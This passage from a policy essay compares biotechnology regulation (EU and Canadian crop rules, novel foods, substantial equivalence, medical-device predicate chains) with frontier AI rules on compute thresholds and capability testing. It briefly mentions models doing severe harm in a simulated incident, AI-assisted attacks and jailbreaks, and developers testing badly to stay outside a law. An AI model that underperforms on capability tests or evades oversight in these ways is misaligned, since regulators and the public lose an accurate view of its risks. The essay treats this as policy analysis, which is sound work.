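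The commission's staff trace the delays to "a regulatory system built on laws that predate biotechnology", and they want Congress to amend those laws. APHIS would regulate plants according to their plausible risks, and would exempt familiar plants or review them faster. For livestock and fish, APHIS would oversee animal health and the FDA would oversee food safety. This would replace regulation under a drug law, which developers say no other country uses for animals. The EPA would have a clear process for regulating insects that control pests. A new office under the president would coordinate the agencies, which the committee of the 1980s was too weak to do.

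These papers are not necessarily the commission's official position, and they rely heavily on developers, who have an interest in faster approval. Still, developers overwhelmingly support the framework's product-based approach, and to make it work they want a new statute with a better trigger rather than a separate regime for biotechnology. Congress could have made this change decades earlier, and USDA and the FDA have shown that they can't easily make it alone. In 2020, USDA considered taking over the regulation of livestock but dropped the idea, partly because the two departments disagreed about their jurisdiction.

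### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

In 1986 the working group could choose existing statutes and still keep review before sale, because the EPA already registered pesticides, the USDA issued permits for plant pests, and the FDA approved food additives. For most products, relying on existing law meant deciding which agency would do the review.

General software has no comparable statute, so regulating frontier models only under existing law leaves them without a general check before release. A government that wanted the kind of protection the framework promised would need new legislation.

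The FDA's 1992 food policy is the closest parallel in biotechnology to an AI policy without compulsory review. Even under that policy, the FDA could require approval for an unfamiliar additive and remove unsafe food from the market.

The case for continuity is also weaker for AI than for crops. Reviewers of an engineered soybean could draw on generations of experience with soybeans. Experience with older software helps with AI-assisted break-ins, but much less with models that attack real companies during tests. The National Research Council's 1989 questions are useful here because regulators can ask them without assuming that everything new is safe or that everything new is dangerous. A model much like its predecessors, running on its developer's own servers, would need fewer precautions than one with unfamiliar abilities that its developer had released for anyone to download and could not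 recall.

The American record also shows why it can be a mistake to use an old law simply because it is available. Under the drug statute, the FDA had to ask whether a gene worked in a salmon, and under the plant-pest statute, USDA had to ask where a crop's DNA came from. When the Commerce Department used export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026, it barred users by nationality, although a dangerous jailbreak works equally well whatever the user's nationality.

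## How Europe and Canada defined what counts as new, and how AI laws do

European legislators chose a definition based on the technique used to produce the plant, although they were free to write any definition, unlike the US Department of Agriculture, which had to work within an old plant-pest law. Canadian officials based theirs on the plant's traits. A good definition covers the dangerous products and no others, which neither Europe nor Canada has quite achieved. Laws on frontier AI models mostly rely on a different measure, the amount of computation used to train the model.

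### Europe's list of techniques

The European Community adopted its first law on releasing genetically modified organisms (GMOs), Directive 90/220, in 1990. Its replacement, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001), defines a GMO as an organism whose genetic material has changed "in a way that does not occur naturally by mating and/or natural recombination". Annexes list techniques that count as genetic modification, such as inserting DNA prepared outside the organism, and techniques that don't, such as in vitro fertilization.

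The developer of a GMO must assess its risks to health and the environment, and needs official consent before planting it outdoors or selling it. Researchers start with small trials and may relax containment only if the previous step went well. Once the product is on sale, the company has to label it, keep it traceable and monitor it for unexpected effects.

The directive classes mutagenesis as genetic modification but exempts the people who use it from all duties. For decades before 1990, breeders had treated seeds with radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, then kept the few useful plants.

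According to Krinke's *GMO directive* (2018), an advisory committee suggested in 1988 that plants produced by mutagenesis shouldn't count as GMOs. Ministers in the Council preferred to call them GMOs and exempt them, and didn't explain why. The most likely reason is in the preamble, which says the law shouldn't apply to techniques with a long safety record. Krinke also suggests a practical reason. Breeders had already crossed mutated plants into so many varieties that nobody could have found the originals. If so, the line between old and new depended partly on what could still be regulated.

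### The 2018 ruling on gene editing

By the 2010s scientists could choose which letters of a plant's DNA to change. Companies argued that this was also mutagenesis and therefore exempt. In 2015 the French farmers' union Confédération paysanne and eight other associations asked a French court to order a ban on herbicide-tolerant rapeseed that breeders had produced by mutagenesis. The French government replied that any danger came from how farmers used the herbicide, not from the plant, and that edited mutations were much like natural ones.

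The French judges referred the question to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union. Its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-528/16* (2018) held that every plant produced by mutagenesis is a GMO, because radiation, chemicals and editing all alter DNA unnaturally. The court limited the exemption to techniques with a long safety record, because the preamble refers to those. Gene editing had mostly developed since 2001 and had no such record, so edited plants needed full approval.

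The judges gave two reasons for caution, both drawn from the French court's account of the science. Editing a plant's own genes can have the same effect as inserting a foreign one, and it lets companies produce new varieties much faster than random mutation does. The speed is a better argument for supervising the industry, since companies that release more varieties have more chances to make a mistake, but it isn't evidence that any particular edited plant is dangerous.

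Many scientists were appalled. Stefan Jansson, a Swedish researcher, photographed his gene-edited cabbage before and after the ruling. "It's still the same plant," he commented, according to the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2018).

The ruling was also hard to enforce. If an edited plant and a naturally mutated one have identical DNA, no laboratory test can tell them apart, so an inspector has to rely on the developer's records. A European Commission study concluded in 2021 that the GMO law wasn't fit for edited plants, partly for this reason.

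### Counting changes to a genome

On 17 June 2026 the EU adopted a separate law for such plants, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026). According to the European Commission, it entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028. Until then, edited plants remain under the 2001 rules.

The regulation covers plants whose developers edited the DNA at chosen places or added genes from a species that breeders could cross with the plant. A plant goes into category 1, and escapes the GMO rules, if its changes could also have happened naturally or through conventional breeding. All other plants go into category 2 and still need approval as GMOs. For a plant that a developer has only edited, the test is numerical:

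- Each change may replace or insert up to 20 nucleotides, the letters of DNA, or delete any number of them.
- A stretch of DNA that codes for a protein may contain no more than three changes.
- The whole plant may have no more than 20 changes for each copy of its genome.

A tomato has two copies of its genome, so it could have up to 40 changes, while bread wheat has six and could have up to 120. A breeder could delete a gene of 5,000 letters and stay in category 1, but inserting 21 letters of new sequence would put the plant in category 2. A longer insertion can stay in category 1 if it is one continuous sequence from a plant that breeders could already have used and it meets further conditions.

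These numbers measure how familiar the changes are, not how dangerous they are. A single mutation could in principle raise the level of a natural toxin in a potato, and 200 others might have no effect. The European Parliament and Council acknowledge in the preamble that checking whether a plant belongs in category 1 "does not involve any risk assessment". Ordinary food and seed law still applies to a category 1 potato, as it would to a conventional potato with the same toxin.

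The law defines its subject by technique and sorts plants by counting changes, with an exception for two traits. A plant that tolerates a herbicide or produces a known insecticide stays out of category 1 however few changes it has. The Commission can revise the numerical limits without new legislation, but it must first publish scientific evidence that they no longer reflect what happens in nature or conventional breeding.

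Consumer and environmental groups dislike the new category. AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026) quotes Luigi Tozzi of Safe Food Advocacy Europe, who says the regulation creates "invisible and undetectable" plants without any labelling or traceability. He exaggerates, because the seeds must carry a label and a public database will list the plants. But his complaint is fair for shoppers, who won't find a label on the food.

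### Canada's rule about traits

Canada has regulated "plants with novel traits" since the 1990s. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency (2009) defines these as plants into which someone has intentionally introduced a trait, "regardless of method". The trait must be new to cultivated plants of that species in Canada, and the plant must have the potential to cause significant environmental harm.

The breeder normally decides whether a plant meets this definition. According to the Canadian Food Inspection Agency's *Directive 94-08*, breeders should rely on their expertise, their familiarity with the product and the scientific literature, and they can ask the agency if they are unsure. This means officials don't have to review routine varieties, but a breeder may overlook a risk before officials see the plant.

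Canadian officials applied the approach in the 1990s when they reviewed two kinds of canola for environmental safety. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency's *Decision Document DD95-01* concerns a line that AgrEvo had given two bacterial genes so that it would survive the herbicide glufosinate. The agency's *Decision Document DD95-03* concerns lines from Pioneer that survived a different herbicide because of mutations in the plant's own genes. In Europe, only AgrEvo's canola would clearly have been a regulated GMO.

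Canada no longer relies only on a plant's traits to decide whether it needs authorization. In its guidance on gene editing, the Canadian Food Inspection Agency (2023) states that plants always need authorization if they contain foreign DNA or have a new, commercially viable tolerance of a herbicide. Foreign DNA is a property of the product, since a laboratory can find it in the finished plant, but its presence doesn't show whether the plant will become a weed. The agency seems to have wanted some simple rules that a breeder could apply without judging the environmental risk.

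The guidance also freed many edited crops from review. In Agriculture and Agri-Food Canada's summary, an edited crop isn't novel if it has no foreign DNA and can't harm the environment (*Chair’s Report to the Minister on the Industry-Government Technical Committee*). Canada and the EU are therefore converging, although they started from opposite principles.

### One mustard plant under each system

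The two systems still differ over herbicide tolerance. BASF developed a mustard that yields an oil like canola's and survives imidazolinone herbicides, which normally kill plants by blocking an enzyme they need to make certain amino acids. Health Canada's *Novel Food Information* explains that BASF made the mustard tolerant by using chemicals to cause mutations in its seeds, which changed one amino acid in each of two proteins.

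Suppose another breeder makes the same two changes by gene editing, and a third inserts a gene for a resistant enzyme from an unrelated species.

| How the breeder made the mustard tolerant | EU until July 2028 | EU from July 2028 | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical mutagenesis of seed | Exempt from GMO rules | Exempt from GMO rules | Review |
| Gene editing | GMO approval | GMO approval, with some requirements adapted to the plant | Review |
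| Gene from an unrelated species | GMO approval | GMO approval | Review |

Farmers would spray all three with the same herbicide, and weeds in any of the fields could become resistant to it. The EU regulation's preamble describes this as a risk "regardless of the breeding technique", yet the regulation does nothing about the mustard made by chemical mutagenesis. European governments can still regulate that mustard nationally, as the 2018 judgment confirmed, and the herbicide itself needs approval. Canada's trigger is better for this crop and this risk.

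Canada's approach also depends less on the company's account of how it made the plant. Cibus had described its herbicide-tolerant canola as gene-edited. According to CBAN (2020), a Canadian group that campaigns against GM crops, officials removed references to editing from their published decision and attributed the mutation to chance during tissue culture. CBAN complained that nobody had announced the change. Canada reviewed the canola anyway, but under Europe's 2018 ruling the plant's legal status could have depended on which account was true.

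### Burk's "perverse innovation"

Dan Burk, an American law professor, uses the term "perverse innovations" for inventions that "ingeniously dodge the intended outcome of regulation" while obeying its text. Wang and colleagues apply the term to the European seed producers' turn to radiation and chemicals, and add that the resulting crops may be at least as risky as GMOs. Radiation alters a plant's DNA in many places at once, and the breeder may not know about most of the changes.

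The exemption probably explains less of breeders' use of mutagenesis than this example suggests. They would have used some under any law, since the method was cheap and decades older than the directive. BASF also brought mutated rice and mustard to Canada, where using mutagenesis didn't exempt it from review. Europe's rule may still have influenced BASF, since a company may want one variety that it can sell everywhere. The exemption made mutagenesis more attractive, and it left the resulting crops unchecked whatever the breeder's motive was.

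A rule based on technique still has some advantages. It can take effect before anyone knows which properties of a new product to worry about, and a company knows from the start whether the rule covers its work. Legislators chose computing power as the trigger in frontier-model laws for similar reasons.

### How the EU's AI Act came to cover general-purpose models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The proposal regulated AI systems mainly by their intended use. It would have banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and put detailed duties on systems for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and judging creditworthiness. Like the American rules on medical devices, it barely covered a model whose developer stated no intended use.

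Governments began adding provisions on general-purpose AI in 2022, and the European Parliament proposed rules for the underlying models in 2023. Late that year, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for the models, partly out of concern for European developers. The act the EU adopted in 2024 kept the categories based on use and added a separate chapter for general-purpose models.

All developers of general-purpose models have some duties under that chapter, such as documenting how they built their models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice narrows these dangers to four: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents.

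A model belongs in the systemic-risk group if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but the developer can rebut this by showing that the model is less capable. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold based on criteria such as its benchmark results, training data and number of users. LawAI points out that exceeding the threshold is therefore sufficient for coverage but not necessary.

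### Where the thresholds fall

The American threshold is ten times higher than the EU's. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. California's SB 53 also uses 10²⁶ and reserves its strictest duties for developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue.

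New York's RAISE Act originally had a different test, which included a minimum training cost of $100 million. Amendments in March 2026 replaced that test with California's language (Maldonado, *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*).

| Law or proposal | Training threshold | Revenue threshold | Other ways for a model to be covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations, which the developer can rebut | None | Designation by the Commission |
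| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | $500 million for the strictest duties | None |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | Same as California | None; the amendments dropped distilled models |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | None |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Same as California | Same as California | None |

A developer can estimate the count with a simple formula:

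*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and *D* is the number of tokens, or words and word fragments, in the training text. For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would therefore need

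6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is nine times the European threshold and just under the American one. The developer would have to notify the European Commission, but the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois wouldn't apply. If the developer trained the same model on 17 trillion tokens, it would use 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, and those laws would apply too. The extra 2 trillion tokens would be unlikely to make the model dangerous.

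The operation count also depends on the model's design. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If this one used a tenth of them, training would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both thresholds, although the model would still have a trillion parameters.

Revenue is even less closely related to danger. The $500 million revenue threshold spares small companies the paperwork, and officials can check it from a company's accounts. But a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no revenue would avoid the strictest duties, however capable its model was. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a threshold based on research spending, which would cover that laboratory.

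### What a count of training leaves out

Maldonado argues that these definitions have no strong technical basis. When the Biden administration chose the 10²⁶ threshold, no model on the market had reached it. Grok 3 became the first to do so in February 2025. Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The threshold was meant for a handful of models but may soon cover many that are well behind the frontier.

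It may also miss capable models. Developers can train a small model to imitate a larger one, a process called distillation, which gives the small model much of the larger one's ability at a fraction of the cost. New York's original act covered distilled models, but the March amendments removed them. Like breeders who used mutagenesis, developers have good reasons for distillation that have nothing to do with the law, mainly that small models are cheaper to run. Capable models can therefore fall outside the law even if nobody is trying to avoid it.

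Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of o1 illustrates another common criticism, that the count ignores computing power used to answer questions. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter. If the trillion-parameter model uses all its parameters, a reply of 500 tokens takes about 10¹⁵ operations. If it first reasons for 50,000 tokens, it uses about 10¹⁷, a hundred times as many. The extra reasoning may let it solve a problem it otherwise couldn't, but its training total stays at 9 × 10²⁵.

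Legislators couldn't easily add this computation to the total, because nobody knows before release how long customers will let a model work on each problem. A total that grew with use would also bring a popular but harmless model under the law before a dangerous one that few people use. California's law does count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so it includes much of the training that teaches a model to reason.

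The best argument for the threshold is that it is easy to check. Developers can estimate the figure before training starts, so they know early whether the law will apply, and officials can tell who must report to them without having to judge what a model might do. Toner and Fist, summarizing workshops held in 2023, add that a high threshold automatically exempts small developers, because they can't afford such large training runs.

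But Toner and Fist also expect strict duties to encourage creative accounting. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers split large sums into smaller ones to avoid the report. The deeper problem, which LawAI describes, is that training computation is a proxy for capability, and capability is a proxy for risk, so a law that relies on training computation can stray far from its purpose.

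The EU's numerical test for edited plants also relies on a proxy, but scientists can observe which mutations occur in nature and in conventional breeding, and adjust the limits to match. There is no comparable natural baseline for how much computation is safe. The Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold as technology improves, while California's law requires only a yearly reassessment. More frequent updates would keep the number of covered models manageable, but the amount of computation still wouldn't measure risk.

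### Measuring capability instead

The closest counterpart to Canada's trigger would be a law that applied to any model with certain dangerous abilities, however its developer trained it. Such a law could cover a distilled model or a clever new design and leave out a large model without those abilities. The White House's secret tests of cyber capabilities are a trigger of this kind. Maldonado wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation consult the private sector, write a public definition based on capability, and update it regularly.

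California nearly adopted something similar. A May 2024 version of SB 1047 covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and any model that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with that much in 2024. Legislators later replaced the performance test, which would have covered cheap but powerful models, with a minimum training cost of $100 million. The cost minimum could only narrow the bill's coverage, because a model had to exceed both the computing and cost thresholds.

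A capability test needs a pass mark, and chance affects whether a model reaches it. Suppose a law covers any model that completes a simulated cyberattack in at least half of its attempts. A model with a true success rate of 40 percent would reach that mark in more than a third of ten-attempt tests, but in only about 3 percent of 100-attempt tests. Running more attempts costs more money but makes this error rare.

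They don't help if the test is poor. A model may fail with one set of tools and succeed with another, so the result depends partly on how hard the testers try. Wang and colleagues' doubts about the link between benchmark scores and real work also apply. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a developer that wants to stay outside the law has an incentive to test badly.

Canada largely avoids these difficulties because its rule covers traits that developers introduce on purpose. BASF knew that its mustard tolerated a herbicide because it developed the plant for that purpose. The developer of a frontier model doesn't choose all its abilities and may learn of some only after release. If an AI law copied Canada's definition word for word, it would miss the abilities that most worry supporters of a separate regime.

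A compute threshold is therefore more useful for deciding who must test than for deciding which models are dangerous. A law could require every developer above a fairly low threshold to run specified tests, with outside checks, and reserve the heavier duties for models that show dangerous abilities. Failing to test would be an offence in itself, which would weaken developers' incentive to avoid finding those abilities. The Canadian agency similarly requires a review of every plant with foreign DNA without assuming that it is harmful.

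The EU's AI Act is already fairly close to this, because its threshold creates only a presumption, which a developer can rebut with evidence about what the model can do. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but it would first have to find out that the model was dangerous, and nobody would have been required to test it.

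## Novel foods and the test of comparison with a familiar product

The laws on modified crops define what is new by the breeder's technique or the plant's traits, but European food law relies mainly on a date. A food can be novel only if people in the European Union ate little of it before 15 May 1997. To judge whether a new food is safe, regulators often compare it with one that people already eat. AI developers now defend new models by a similar comparison with models already in use.

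### How Europe decides that a food is new

The date is when the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 258/97* (1997) took effect. Under the regulation, a company with a novel food applied to the country where it planned to sell the food first. A national body assessed the food within three months, and other governments then had 60 days to object. An objection moved the decision to the EU level.

The law had a simpler procedure for some foods that were "substantially equivalent" to existing ones in composition, nutritional value, metabolism, intended use and undesirable substances. A company only had to notify the European Commission when it put such a food on sale. The Commission had 60 days to pass the notice on, so people could be eating the food for two months before most governments heard about it.

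Foods made from genetically modified organisms but no longer containing them, such as refined oil from modified rapeseed, could use the shortcut, but a fresh modified tomato could not. Levidow, Murphy and Carr (2007), in *Recasting “Substantial Equivalence”*, recount that several foods reached the market this way in the late 1990s. British advisers then decided that the shortcut suited only highly processed foods with no intact DNA or protein. EU guidelines soon adopted this stricter view, and genetically modified foods later got their own law.

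The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2015/2283* (2015) replaced the 1997 law at the start of 2018 and dropped the shortcut. It kept the cutoff date and expanded the list of food categories from six to ten, adding cell cultures and engineered nanomaterials among others. A food is novel if it falls into at least one category and Europeans ate little of it before the cutoff date. Eating habits in countries that joined the EU later also count, so a food common in Poland in 1996 isn't novel, even though Poland joined in 2004.

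A company can sell a novel food only if the food is on an EU list. The European Food Safety Authority normally has nine months to give an opinion, and the Commission then has seven months to propose a decision. The Authority still considers, where appropriate, whether the food is as safe as similar foods already on sale.

The date measures how familiar a food is to Europeans, which is only loosely related to how dangerous it is. Kidney beans are poisonous unless cooked properly, but they aren't novel. Chia seeds needed authorization although people in Central America had eaten them for centuries. Jukes, a food-law specialist at the University of Reading, notes that countries outside the EU complained about such barriers.

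The 2015 law therefore added a route for traditional foods. The company must show that a significant number of people in at least one country outside the EU have eaten the food as part of their customary diet for at least 25 years, and it must supply data on what the food contains. National governments and the Authority have four months to raise reasoned safety objections. If nobody does, the Commission must authorize the food. The Commission authorized fonio, a West African cereal, through this route in 2018. *Regulating Traditional Foods from Third Countries Within EU has Produced Mixed Results* (2020), by the law firm Keller and Heckman, describes the route's record as mixed.

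### Substantial equivalence as the OECD framed it

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) introduced substantial equivalence to food safety in 1993 because whole foods are hard to test. Toxicologists usually test an additive by feeding animals far more of it than a person would eat, then set a limit well below any harmful dose. Codex Alimentarius' *Codex Principles and Guidelines on Foods Derived from Biotechnology* (2003) explains that this method rarely works for a whole food. A rat can't eat a hundred times a normal helping of potatoes, and a diet of little else could make it ill for reasons unrelated to the genetic modification.

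The OECD's *Safety Evaluation of Foods Derived by Modern Biotechnology* recommends comparing the new food with a familiar one. The reviewer first chooses a comparator, usually the conventional version of the same food. Chemists then measure the important nutrients and known toxins in both. In potatoes, the toxins include alkaloids. Any further safety work concentrates on the differences.

One OECD example is a potato with an added gene for a plant virus's coat protein. People already eat this protein in potatoes infected with the virus, and nobody has linked it to poisoning. If the modified potato contains roughly as much of the protein as an infected one, and its alkaloid and nutrient levels haven't changed, the reviewer can call the modified potato substantially equivalent.

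A cowpea protein that interferes with digestion needs more thought. It is harmless in cowpeas because cooking inactivates it, so a reviewer would have to check whether people also cook the plant that now contains it. Reviewers using the OECD's method therefore consider how people use a food as well as its chemistry.

The OECD concluded that a substantially equivalent food "can be treated in the same manner with respect to safety". It didn't say how different two foods could be and still count as equivalent.

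### The dispute in *Nature*

In October 1999 Erik Millstone, Eric Brunner and Sue Mayer criticised this gap in a *Nature* article called "Beyond 'Substantial Equivalence'". They argued that nobody had defined the concept precisely, that it favoured chemical measurements over biological, toxicological and immunological tests, and that it discouraged research into risks. They called it "a commercial and political judgement masquerading as if it were scientific", in a passage that Levidow and colleagues quote.

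*Nature* printed several replies a week later. In the *Guardian*, Radford (1999) quotes the biologists Anthony Trewavas and Christopher Leaver as saying that the critics' argument would apply equally to every conventionally bred crop. Breeders would have to test each variety with every herbicide, fertilizer and disease, and "would be drowning in toxicity tests". Derek Burke, a former chairman of Britain's advisory committee on novel foods, added that 300 million Americans were eating the disputed soybeans with no sign of a problem.

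Peter Kearns of the OECD and Paul Mayers of Health Canada replied that substantial equivalence guided a safety assessment and didn't replace one. In a separate response, Miller (1999), a former FDA official who had served on the OECD group, called the concept "regulatory shorthand" for foods that didn't need special scrutiny. He also accused the critics of inconsistency because they accepted conventional crosses between species that never breed in nature.

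The defenders had a good case about what regulators did. For the Monsanto soybean that the critics singled out, reviewers had seen a mouse study of the added protein and measurements of known soya allergens. Burke's point about 300 million Americans is weaker evidence, because a sudden poisoning would probably have come to light, but a small rise in a common illness could easily have gone unnoticed.

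The critics were right about the definition. Miller wrote in another 1999 article, quoted by Levidow and colleagues, that the concept "neither specifies nor limits" the testing a new food needs. This concedes much of the critics' point. Levidow and colleagues also observe that the OECD's staff had come to stress a wider range of tests than the 1993 report did.

In 2003, Codex Alimentarius, which sets international food standards, adopted guidelines that call substantial equivalence a starting point and "not a safety assessment in itself". They allow comparison only with foods that have a record of safe, common use, and exclude modified foods as comparators "for the foreseeable future". A reviewer therefore compares the tenth generation of a modified soybean with ordinary soybeans, not with the ninth generation. The United States had proposed allowing modified foods as comparators, but other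 governments didn't accept this.

Even a comparison with a well-chosen product covers only the properties that somebody measures. In November 2026, USDA tentatively found that a soybean engineered to produce casein posed no greater plant-pest risk than conventional soybeans, according to Protein Report's *Upside Foods launches cell-cultured chicken in California restaurants* (2026). Casein is a milk protein that can cause serious allergic reactions. The plant-pest comparison doesn't cover that danger, so someone else has to assess it.

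### Cultivated meat under two systems

Conventional meat is only a partial guide to assessing cultivated meat. Producers take cells from an animal and grow them in tanks, so the chicken or beef they make was never part of a whole animal.

American officials regulated cultivated meat under their existing powers. Under a 2019 agreement, the FDA oversees the collection and growth of the cells, and USDA takes over at harvest, inspecting the processing and approving the labels for meat and poultry. The first cultivated chicken went on sale in 2023. Upside Foods launched a second-generation chicken in California in November 2026, after clearance from both agencies, according to Framtiden's *UPSIDE Foodsが米国で2度目の認可を得て培養鶏肉を発売、レストランや食堂での提供がスタート* (2026).

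In the EU, cell culture is one of the ten categories of novel food, so cultivated meat must be on the EU list. Italy and Hungary have banned its retail sale anyway, according to the University of Auckland's *Policy & regulation*. Britain inherited the EU's novel-food rules, but a deal reached in November 2026 lets it keep assessing the safety of cultivated meat itself (Astley, 2026, *EU-UK reset agreement grants exemption for cultivated meat and precision fermentation*).

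The Good Food Institute (GFI), a non-profit that promotes alternatives to conventional meat, lists Singapore, the United States and Australia in *Where cultivated meat can be sold*. Singapore approved cultivated duck in April 2026 and cultivated beef in August. GFI APAC's *Why Singapore’s World-First Cultivated Beef and Duck Approvals Matter* (2026) calls the beef approval the world's first, but Just Food reports that Israel's health ministry cleared beef from the same company, Aleph Farms, in January 2024. GFI APAC counts nearly a dozen completed approvals worldwide.

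Both the United States and the EU check cultivated meat before sale, so the label "novel" probably matters less to producers than whose agreement they need. In the United States a company deals with two agencies, while in the EU it also needs a decision involving representatives of every member state.

Neither system can settle whether the meat is safe just by comparing it with ordinary chicken. The protein and fat may match, but cultivated meat may contain residues from its growth medium, which farmed chicken does not. FoodNavigator's *Cultivated meat* (2026) notes that studies have not found harm but that long-term evidence is limited. Companies also use different methods. Aleph Farms grows beef on a scaffold of plant protein, while Upside grows chicken without one. The Singapore Food Agency's *SFA List of Approved Novel Foods* (2026) deals with this by describing each approved food's cell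 line, growth medium and manufacturing controls, as well as the finished product.

### What the test would mean for software

The comparison works well for conventional software. If a programmer changes the overtime rule in a payroll program, a colleague can list the altered lines and check that every other calculation still gives the same result.

The comparison test works less well for a frontier model, because further training can alter billions of internal numbers at once. A reviewer would learn almost nothing from a list of those changes, so the reviewer has to compare what the two models do. AI evaluators also have no complete list of dangerous abilities to test for, whereas potato specialists know which poisons to measure.

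An earlier AI model is also a less reliable comparator than a familiar food. Codex calls for a food with a history of common use, and the EU's route for traditional foods requires 25 years of use. A frontier model may have been in use for only a few months when its successor arrives, too short a time for people to discover everything it can do.

The risk of a model, like that of cowpeas, depends partly on how it is used, so two identical models can carry different risks if only one is free to download.

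### How long chains of comparison let bad devices through

American regulators have compared new versions of medical devices with earlier ones for decades. Miller recalls that the OECD took the term "substantial equivalence" from the FDA's rules for medical devices, at the suggestion of the White House adviser John Cohrssen.

A manufacturer using this route, known as 510(k), names an earlier device as a "predicate". The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and it must either use the same technology or perform as safely and effectively without raising different kinds of safety questions. The manufacturer usually doesn't need a clinical trial, and the route saves a great deal of work for small changes, such as a new handle on a surgical tool.

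But the FDA may have cleared the predicate by comparing it with an even older device, and so on back to products on sale before May 1976, when Congress introduced the system. Congress let most of those products stay on the market without a full safety review. A chain of correct comparisons can therefore begin with a device that nobody properly tested.

In 2013 Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the ancestry of an artificial hip with a metal ball and socket, which its maker, DePuy, had recalled in 2010. About one in eight patients had needed another operation within five years. The hip's clearance relied on a chain of 95 devices spanning more than five decades, each resembling an earlier one. But DePuy had never had to show in a clinical trial that this combination of parts was safe.

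The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, concluded in 2011 that 510(k) clearance was not a finding of safety and effectiveness, and recommended replacing the system. In 2018 the FDA proposed encouraging manufacturers to use predicates no more than ten years old. Newer predicates would help if devices are getting safer, because each new device would face a higher standard, but they wouldn't stop a gradual decline in which every device is slightly worse than the one before.

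### Developers' claims that a new model adds little risk

Developers release most major models with a system card or model card, a document that describes the tests they ran and the risks they found. These documents and other company statements often compare the model with ones already in use.

OpenAI relied on two comparisons when it released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, in August 2025. Its researchers trained copies of the model to be as dangerous as they could make them in biology and cyberattacks. These copies still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "high" danger level. OpenAI also found that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological abilities available in downloadable models but didn't substantially advance them.

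These comparisons support different conclusions. The comparison with o3 relies on a fixed danger level, which doesn't change when another developer releases a model. The comparison with other downloadable models depends on what competitors have already released, so each release can make the next one easier to justify.

Anthropic made the same kind of argument against the controls on Fable 5 in June 2026, pointing out that other public models could find the same minor flaws. That is a good reason to doubt that withdrawing Fable 5 would stop anyone from finding them, but it is less relevant to harder attacks.

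A new model can also compare well with a bad predecessor. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models did severe harm much less often than Mythos 5, but still about 30 percent of the time. They would easily pass a test that only required them to be safer than Mythos 5, but hardly anyone would call a 30 percent rate acceptable without knowing much more about how realistic the simulation was.

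Comparisons with released models are still useful when a developer is deciding about a single release. If an equally capable model is already free to download, withholding another may protect nobody. This reasoning becomes a problem when every developer follows it and uses its rivals' latest models as the baseline.

### Fifteen small steps

Suppose a regulator lets a developer skip a full review if a new version is no more than 5 percent more capable than the last. If every version uses the whole allowance, the capability of version *n* is

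*C*ₙ = *C*₀ × 1.05ⁿ

where *C*₀ is the capability of the original. After fourteen versions the model is 1.98 times as capable as the original, and after fifteen it is 2.08 times as capable. No version has failed the comparison. A developer that released one every two months would get there in two and a half years.

Now suppose the regulator keeps comparing each version with the original and requires a full review once a version is more than 25 percent more capable.

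| Version | Capability (original = 100) | Compared with the previous version | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 5% higher: passes | 5% higher: passes |
| 4 | 122 | 5% higher: passes | 22% higher: passes |
| 5 | 128 | 5% higher: passes | 28% higher: full review |
| 10 | 163 | 5% higher: passes | 63% higher: full review |
| 15 | 208 | 5% higher: passes | 108% higher: full review |

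The fixed comparator catches the fifth version, even though its allowance is five times as large. It also makes the change easier to measure. If the original model completes 100 of 200 test tasks, the next version would be expected to complete 105, and chance alone often produces a larger gap than that. The tenth version would be expected to complete about 163, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

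No single number measures capability, and a small gain in one ability can mean a large increase in danger. Suppose a cyberattack has 20 steps. A model that completes each step 90 percent of the time will finish the whole attack in about 12 percent of attempts. If its success rate on each step rises by 5 percent, to 94.5 percent, it will finish in about 32 percent. A regulator should therefore also measure how often a model finishes the complete attack, as Britain's AI Security Institute did with its simulated company network.

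A permanently fixed comparator eventually saves no work, because every version in the table from the fifth onward needs a full review. The regulator could instead make each fully reviewed version the next comparator. It would then fully review only versions 5, 10 and 15, and the rest could pass on comparison alone.

In outline, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 compared a new model with the last one to receive a comprehensive assessment. It called for another assessment when the new model was notably more capable or when six months' worth of improvements had built up. But a company can rewrite its own policy, so the rule would be firmer if it were written into law.

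The FDA's change control plans already allow something similar for medical AI. A plan can require a retrained tumour detector to meet a fixed level of accuracy, regardless of how accurate the previous version was. Makers of biologics also have to compare their products before and after a manufacturing change.

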